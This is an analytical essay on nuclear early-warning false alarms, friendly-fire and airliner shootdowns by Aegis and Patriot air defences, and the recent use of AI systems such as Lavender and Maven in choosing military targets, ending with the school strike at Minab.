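On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. At four that morning the Pentagon war room called William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had reported the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast, and that the war room should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call too. The experience made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

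On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. The computed area of possible impact for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers' conference about the launch ended about five minutes later, when they could see that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

In both cases the sensors had detected something, but faults in computers and communications equipment also produced warnings without any detection. NORAD spokesmen cited by Hart and Goldwater could only estimate how often this happened, at perhaps two or three times a year, because nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980.

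### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. The National Security Archive puts the number at 1,400 missiles. The same information appeared at SAC and in the Pentagon war room.

The fullest official account is a memo to Carter from Harold Brown, his defense secretary, who reported that a test attack scenario had got into the live warning display. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed the memo to Brzezinski, commenting that Brown had added very little but that the president should have a chance to read it, "if only for the record".

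It is still unclear how a simulated Soviet attack reached NORAD's regular display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives much the same account. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation inexplicably moved into the regular display. Investigators spent four months on the problem. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), then told the Air Force chief of staff that they could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

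Given time, an engineer can find the mistake in a single rule-based program tested on its own. This was less true of a network of new computers that people were testing and using at the same time. The Air Force had accepted the system in September 1979 although it was deficient, according to testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The auditors blamed poor planning and an attempt to fit NORAD's needs to a particular type of equipment.

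The crew at Cheyenne Mountain could not tell at once that the attack was fake, so they started the alerts and checks that procedure required for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions, because some of their data came straight from the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. NORAD staff began to notice them at about the one-minute mark. The war room called a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may have different end points.

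Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear unit had been ordered to raise its alert. Brown had better access to the facts and seems unlikely to have misled the president in a top-secret memo, but he was also defending his department.

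The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars detected none and the warning satellites showed no launches. This exposed the error, because both systems were working normally and would have detected a real attack of that size.

As an immediate remedy, Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then got a separate site for testing. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says the site would prevent errors like the one in 1979, because NORAD could now develop and test all its software away from the operational computers. The site started work in September 1980, and Hart and Goldwater note that officials approved it in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

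Brown told Carter that the events gave him "considerable reassurance", but Carter wrote on the memo that this was "a serious mistake" which someone should have reported to him immediately. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* records both this note and one by Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, who called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and could not tell from it what had happened.

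### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD's system produced false attack warnings on three more days in 1980. On 28 May a screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody had time to react. The alarm on 3 June lasted about half an hour. Brown described the sequence of events to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June 1980 | Event |
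|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon war room's screen shows 200, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly after | A display shows 220 land-based missiles, all as having already landed; a threat assessment conference begins; Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off; NORAD reports that there is no attack |
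| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same layout as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, which is why the false counts consist almost entirely of twos and zeros. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and each command post could receive a different figure. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its crew could not see what the equipment was sending to the other posts.

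Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on the pins of the 46-cent chip, and the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip itself was at fault. That diagnosis is probably right, but Brown also told Carter, in a report quoted by the National Security Archive, that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

SAC moved its crews before anyone had decided whether the warning was real, because the duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of an attack. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that SAC no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers permanently in the air, so their crews had to start moving at once, however unlikely the warning looked. Starting engines takes little effort and can be reversed, so it makes sense to do it on weak evidence.

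Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The war room's duty officer then called the threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference triggered the take-off in the Pacific. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that Atlantic Command also incorrectly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles, adding a human error to the one caused by the chip.

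NORAD next ran the computers exactly as it had on 3 June to find the fault. The error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC's screen again filled with missiles. Technicians had installed a software trap to prevent a repeat, but it did not catch the error, and SAC's crews returned to their aircraft and started the engines. They stood down 17 minutes after the first false display. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the president's airborne command post did not move this time.

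Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they disbelieved the screens for three reasons: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. If the faulty chip had sent every post the same plausible, steadily rising count, the officers would have had only the first reason to doubt it.

Even that check was incomplete, because only the satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four command posts. Data from the other sensors, including the big northern radars, reached SAC and the Pentagon only through NORAD's computers. When the screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles detected by the northern radars, SAC's officers could not look at the radars' own data. They had to rely on the satellites, which would have detected the launches, and on a telephone call to NORAD.

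The repairs after June added programs that checked each outgoing message against the original data and a display that showed NORAD what it was sending. They also changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and linked the command posts with continuous voice lines. New instructions required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before sending anyone to the aircraft.

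Brown told Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", but also that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. The controllers were good at recognising bad data, but afterwards there was "an air of confusion". Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a few minutes of false data on the screens, which could not be determined from the false alarms or the repairs.

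Even after the improvements, a House committee described severe deficiencies in the warning system in March 1982. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* summarised these as dangerous obsolescence. In September 1985 the GAO testified that NORAD had addressed the faults behind the earlier false reports, but that false reports continued. NORAD and the other command posts also processed data differently, so they might have reached different assessments in a real attack.

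The famous story of Brzezinski's night-time call probably belongs to June 1980, not the previous November. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive in 2012 placed the call on 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) sets that day's whole alarm at 3 a.m., but the November alarm happened in mid-morning, Washington time. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits better, because SAC's screen went wrong at 2:26 that morning and 2,200 is the sort of number the chip produced.

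### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a land-based missile. They then reported four more. The data came from Oko, a new Soviet network of early-warning satellites.

The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. They watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle from elongated orbits, so that a rising missile's hot plume would stand out against the blackness of space. *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (2000), by Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol, explains that the satellite, the sun and the missile fields had lined up that night, sending an unusual amount of reflected light into the sensor. The software treated the bright spots as plumes. As at Thule, the equipment had detected something real in conditions its designers had not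 allowed for.

No Soviet log is public, so the timeline rests mostly on the account of Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty. He suspected an error when the first missile appeared, because he had learned in training that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles. Four more then appeared, but five made little more sense to him than one. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the computer had given the alert its highest reliability rating, but he knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it.

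Ground radar could not help Petrov at first because it cannot detect missiles below the horizon. For several minutes it would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real. Petrov treated the alarm as false and waited. Accounts differ on whether he reported it to his superiors as a malfunction or delayed reporting it, and on how much depended on him. The radars continued to show nothing, and no missiles arrived.

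So a judgement about American plans came first, and the lack of a radar track then supported it. That judgement was sound for five missiles, but it would have been no use against a fault like the one in 1980, when a bad chip could make the warning system show 2,020 missiles as easily as two.

David Hoffman reported in The Washington Post in 1999 that programmers afterwards rewrote the software meant to filter out reflections. The Soviet system later also compared Oko's readings with those of a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator. Because that satellite sees the same clouds from a different angle, a reflection that dazzles one satellite is unlikely to dazzle the other.

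### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a large rocket climbing off the coast of Norway. Scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry.

Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks beforehand, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Without it, they had reason to be suspicious of a lone missile, because Russian planners feared that a single warhead exploding high above the country might blind their radars just before the main attack. The small number of missiles was therefore less reassuring than it had been for Petrov, who could argue that nobody starts a nuclear war with five.

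The crew reported the launch, and the warning reached Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that the alarm was as grave as this suggests. Yeltsin and his commanders followed the rocket on radar, which showed within minutes that it was heading away from Russia, towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Forden has argued that the early-warning satellites also helped, since they showed no launches from the American missile fields. Russia and Norway then changed how they passed on launch notices so that the next one would reach the radar operators.

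### The six alarms compared

| Alarm | Cause | What exposed the error | First mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar system took echoes from the moon for missiles | Khrushchev's presence in New York; no missiles landed | Machine's |
| Moorestown, 1962 | Operators ran a test tape as a satellite passed | No explosion at the predicted time | Person's |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test scenario reached the live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Unresolved: person's, machine's or both |
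| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip put twos into routine messages | Sensors showed no attack; counts were erratic and differed between command posts | Machine's |
| Oko, 1983 | Satellite software took sunlight on clouds for missile plumes | Too few missiles for a first strike; then no sign on ground radar | Machine's |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Launch notice did not reach the radar crews | Radar track led away from Russia | Person's |

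Human error started two of these false alarms and machine error started three, if following a badly designed rule counts as machine error. Independent sensors exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, and in 1983 ground radar supported a conclusion that Petrov had already reached. At Moorestown in 1962 the radars that could have checked the warning were out of action, and at Thule in 1960 there was no second kind of sensor to check it against.

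## Accidents with automated air defence

Nobody fired a weapon in any of the six nuclear false alarms, so how close the crews came to a launch remains a matter of judgement. Air-defence crews, however, have fired on misidentified aircraft. In the two best-investigated cases, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

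The Vincennes carried Aegis, a naval system that links long-range radar, computers and missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land. Both use rule-based software to sort what the radar detects by criteria such as speed, height and course. Both also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code.

### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai. The plane left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

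A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar picture second by second and most of the buttons operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with what the crew said they saw.

| | On the Aegis tapes | In the crew's reports |
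|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, as the control tower had assigned | Also Mode II, code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |

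The F-14 label came first, after the sailor in charge of identification saw the military code on a separate IFF device. He had selected the airliner as it took off, but the device kept querying the area around the airport until its setting was moved by hand, which he didn't do for almost 90 seconds. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, since atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis system, which ties each reply to a particular aircraft, never recorded the military code.

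Another operator then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screens at the front of the room. The tag was a sailor's guess, displayed beside the radar data. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not even tell a large one from a small one. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

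The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. Three others believed this too, though perhaps not independently. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but didn't look at it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

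Rogers had his own display set to show the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books fell off the desks. He had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. In Blair's timeline, a nuclear warning crew has slightly less time than that to state how confident it is.

### Whose mistake it was

Fogarty's inquiry concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would discredit Aegis, but the leaked findings blamed the operators.

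The inquiry could not fully explain why the aircraft was reported to be descending. Medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced that a fighter is attacking unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. The petty officer may also have mixed up range and altitude, since the range was falling.

Some later analysts suspect a mix-up over track numbers, the labels that ships use to share radar contacts. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131 to match another American ship. The number 4474 soon belonged to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. The inquiry's timeline shows an operator on the Vincennes calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. The strike aircraft was then flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner. This could be a coincidence,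 but if it isn't, the system's reuse of track numbers contributed to the error.

The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been an "unidentified assumed hostile" heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crews had local orders to give that kind of label to everything that took off from Iran.

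If Crowe was right, a crew that read every number correctly would probably have fired anyway, and the default label was largely at fault. But Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and held off because the aircraft was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. He might well have hesitated again if he had known it was climbing steadily. Crowe also had a stake in the question, because he had at first told the press that the plane was diving, outside its corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out. The tapes contradicted that account, which might otherwise have stood.

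The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. His task was easier because the airliner was not flying towards him.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, counts the Vincennes among accidents that flaws in acquisition and software development helped cause. The evidence gives this view considerable support. The finding that the crew misread sound data fits the altitude error better than the IFF error. The crew read a real IFF signal correctly, but a clumsy device led them to attach it to the wrong aircraft. Even the altitude was hard to find on the big screens, and Crowe recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside each contact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S.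 Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, but no discipline for anyone.

Trusting a machine too much only partly explains the Vincennes shootdown, though people sometimes cite it as an example. The crew did overtrust one stray IFF reading, but after that they trusted each other and hardly consulted the machine. Aegis did not fire by itself, and the crew had difficulty launching the missiles. One operator pressed the wrong button several times when the system prompted him to select a weapon, and another pressed a request for missile guidance more than 20 times before it went through. These extra steps gave nobody a reason to check the altitude.

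### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Army and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage.

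Patriot also shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. The Tornado's two airmen died, as did the F/A-18's pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and its pilot bombed the radar in response.

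The software had classified one of the lost aircraft, by the usual account the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile and the other, the F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was flying back to base, but to the battery below it appeared to be a missile descending on the battery's radar. The British military inquiry reportedly found that the battery had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew that engaged the F/A-18 probably had less. In either case, if an operator had paused to question the classification and it had been correct, he or the people he was defending could have been killed.

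The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. First, IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot shared little data with other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Army's operating procedure did not suit the war. It was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

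Those figures show how a rare error can still make trust dangerous. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its eleven known targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles in the same month, the same two mistakes would have been about one target in 450, and an operator could sensibly have approved whatever the software proposed. Operators needed to know whether they were facing few missiles or many, and neither their training nor their displays made that easy.

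The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures" in its introduction to an essay by John Hawley. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, led work on the problem inside the Army. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) and his earlier Army reports are usually cited for the complaints that the Army automated Patriot without working out what job that left for the operators, and then trained them too little to do it. Hawley's diagnosis is close to the Defense Science Board's, but it implies that the board's remedy of giving operators more control helps only if they have the skill to use it.

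Academic work on automation bias often uses these shootdowns as an example, as *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* does. The term fits loosely, because a battery crew with no IFF response and a poor link to headquarters may have had no contrary evidence to ignore. The crew could still have suspected that a lone "missile" was probably something else, given the thousands of friendly aircraft overhead. Petrov reasoned in much this way in 1983, but he had been taught what a real attack should look like, and his bunker was not the apparent target.

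### How the Army and the Navy ran similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis because they have nearly the same capabilities. In both, crews can identify contacts by hand or leave it to the software. In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire, while in fully automatic mode the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

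| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Automatic engagement, under guidance of 2002 | Decisions by people, with several qualified sailors involved in identifying a contact |
| Training | Rote drills; operators learned to react quickly and trust the system | A 1991 manual warns that IFF may malfunction and stresses the operators' responsibility |
| Power to override | Operators can halt an automatic engagement and must approve a semi-automatic one | The same |

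As the last row shows, operators of both systems had the same formal authority to refuse. Yet in at least one of the Patriot shootdowns, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot. Kahn and colleagues add that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged trust in the system. That success was weak evidence for 2003, since a good record against missiles does little to show how often the software will mistake an aircraft for a missile.

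The Navy half of the comparison is weaker. The training manual dates from three years after the Vincennes fired, so its caution may be a result of the accident. It also requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the right IFF response doesn't come. A crew that followed this rule could shoot down an airliner without any help from software. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe's review says the system was never meant to identify types of aircraft. The crew had instead overlooked figures that pointed to an airliner, which is easier to do than overruling a machine that has labelled the aircraft as one.

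The broader conclusion is reasonably sound. The Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on its people, and both killed people they did not intend to attack. Three shootdowns are too few to show which approach is safer.

### What carries over to AI decision support

The problem of rare threats is almost the same in nuclear warning. A machine-learning classifier built to detect nuclear attack would process data from thousands of harmless launches a year and, with luck, never from a real attack. If its designers tuned it for the worst case, as the Army did with Patriot, it would operate throughout its service in conditions it was not tuned for.

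People can come to treat a doubtful label as fact as it passes between them. On the Vincennes, a doubtful signal became a spoken report in about a minute, then a tag on the big screens, and then something the captain reported to his superiors as fact. His commander agreed to the engagement but had no way to check the label in the time available. An error in an AI-written intelligence summary could come to be accepted in the same way over weeks. AI software that selects targets in war raises the same problem over hours or days.

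The Vincennes crew would have spared Iran Air 655 if they had trusted the data from Aegis, which were accurate measurements. Less trust in the machine might have saved the Tornado. The apparent lesson of the Vincennes, to trust the data, applies poorly to a large language model because its summary is not a measurement. If the summary listed a climbing aircraft as descending, there might be no other number on the console to reveal the error, unless the designers had kept the radar feed separate.

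Accidents with machine learning would also be harder to investigate. Patriot's rules were readable, but the Defense Science Board still found that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed. With a machine-learning classifier, even a complete record of its inputs and outputs might not be enough to determine this.

Newer AI could compare what a crew says with what the radar shows, which Aegis did not do. On the Vincennes, software monitoring the voice circuit could have warned the crew that they were reporting a descent while the radar showed a climb. This would help only if the crew had time to take in another warning and the software did not raise it too often. A simple arrow beside each contact, showing whether it was climbing or descending, might have done nearly as well without AI.

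ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that cites Aegis and Patriot as precedents, argues that brittle or opaque software is a problem for designers rather than operators, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It recommends that the military certify such systems before awarding contracts. The Vincennes and Patriot cases mostly support this, since the hidden altitude, the IFF setting and the automatic default were all in place before the crews took their posts. But certifiers would have to test systems under the conditions in which crews will use them. A test against a heavy missile attack would have shown Patriot at its best, but the Army would have learned very little from it about how the system would perform in a month with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights.

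## AI in targeting in recent wars

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had at most a few minutes to judge an object that seemed to be flying at them. In Gaza and Iran, armies have used newer software, much of it based on machine learning, to pick targets on the ground. An attacker usually chooses when to strike such targets, so there should be more time to check them. Officers and officials have told journalists that people often rushed or skipped these checks.

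The evidence on AI in targeting is weaker than the evidence on the older accidents. Most of what the public knows about its use in Gaza comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. For Iran, most comes from anonymous American officials, because the Pentagon has withheld its inquiry into the worst strike.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

American targeting starts from a database. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps thousands of possible targets on file, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry up to date. Analysts or software nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them. Software can now help with each of these steps.

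| Step | What software can do | How an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Put drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | An old image looks as current as a new one |
| Identify | Label a shape as a launcher, or score how closely a person's data resemble a known militant's | The object or person is unlike the examples the software learned from |
| Nominate | Add coordinates, a priority and a suggested weapon | A doubtful label becomes an entry on a list |
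| Vet | Draft a legal justification; flag old information | Reviewers read the summary and never open the original data |
| Approve | Show the commander a finished package | The commander assumes that somebody has checked it |
| Assess damage | Compare images from before and after | The images confirm a hit on the building but not that it was the right building |

A misread image and a bad database entry need different checks. If a classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a person looking at the same picture may well notice. But if the database lists a school as a barracks, looking more closely at the roof probably won't help, because the two can look alike from above. Someone has to find other evidence, such as a playground or a school website.

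### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, made the system widely known. His sources said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

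According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was a man. According to the same passage, the army knew that the software made what the army itself considered errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to a militant group.

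If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review every name in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If nine in ten of the wrongly listed people were men, a review that checked only for sex would have removed 370 of them and left 3,330 on the list.

The Conversation describes two other systems from the same reporting. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, while Where's Daddy? tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. If Lavender had marked the wrong man, accurate tracking would not correct the mistake, and Where's Daddy? would still alert the military when he came home.

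The military disputes much of this. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement that The Guardian published, the military described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

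"Advisory" and "rubber stamp" could both be accurate. An officer who must approve each name has the final say, even if he spends only 20 seconds on it. The disagreement is about what officers did in practice, which a written rule can't settle. Logs of how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would nearly settle it, but the military hasn't published any. The journalists have testimony but no logs, so the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate rather than a measured average. The error rate is usually said to come from a manual check of a few hundred names, but nobody has published the sample or the definition of a militant used in the check. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

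The testimony is fairly credible because it is specific and reflects badly on the people who gave it. Reviews were probably often very short in the early weeks, but the testimony is not enough to conclude that this was true of the whole war.

Lavender may be a case of accepting known errors, though many people treat it as a plain case of overtrust. An officer who thinks nearly every mark is correct overtrusts the software. A commander who knows that one in ten is wrong and approves the list anyway has an accurate belief about the software and a high tolerance for killing the wrong people. Better information about reliability might change the officer's behaviour but would not change the commander's.

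### Maven before the Iran war

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, under Shanahan, to help analysts who had more surveillance data than they could watch. Google declined to renew its contract for the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

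In the best-known accuracy figures, which date from early 2024 or earlier, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven did worse away from the desert terrain that dominated its training data.

These figures are out of date because the Pentagon has since changed the system a great deal. They also measure only whether software can recognise an object, which is a small part of deciding whether to bomb it. Whether a 60 per cent success rate is good enough depends on how much checking follows. It isn't bad for a tool that only suggests where an analyst should look next, but it would be terrible if the suggestions went more or less straight to a commander.

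LLMs have made it harder for people to keep checking targets properly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the system. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added LLMs, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. Manson thinks the speed is quietly eroding people's ability to verify what they approve. A staff that can properly vet 1,000 targets a day but receives 5,000 would have to leave 4,000 waiting or give each target a fifth of the attention.

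### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, an average of nearly 500 a day.

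A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and, by the Israeli military's account, the two militaries had put "thousands of hours" into their lists beforehand. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

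According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Accounts differ on Claude's role. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets semi-autonomously and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* states that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. Both could be right, since Claude could rank targets without creating them. Ranking still matters when there are more targets than missiles available that day, because it largely determines which buildings get hit first.

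Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), said that people would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot, and when to shoot". He also said that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. He presented this speed as an advantage, and militarily it was, but some of the time saved had presumably been spent on checking.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

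The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016. The school had its own website, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

The military finished its first two rounds of damage assessment within a week, and both indicated that an American strike had hit the school. It also became clear early on that the intelligence about the site was out of date. Officials are supposed to check old DIA entries against recent imagery, but nobody seems to have done so here, or at least not successfully.

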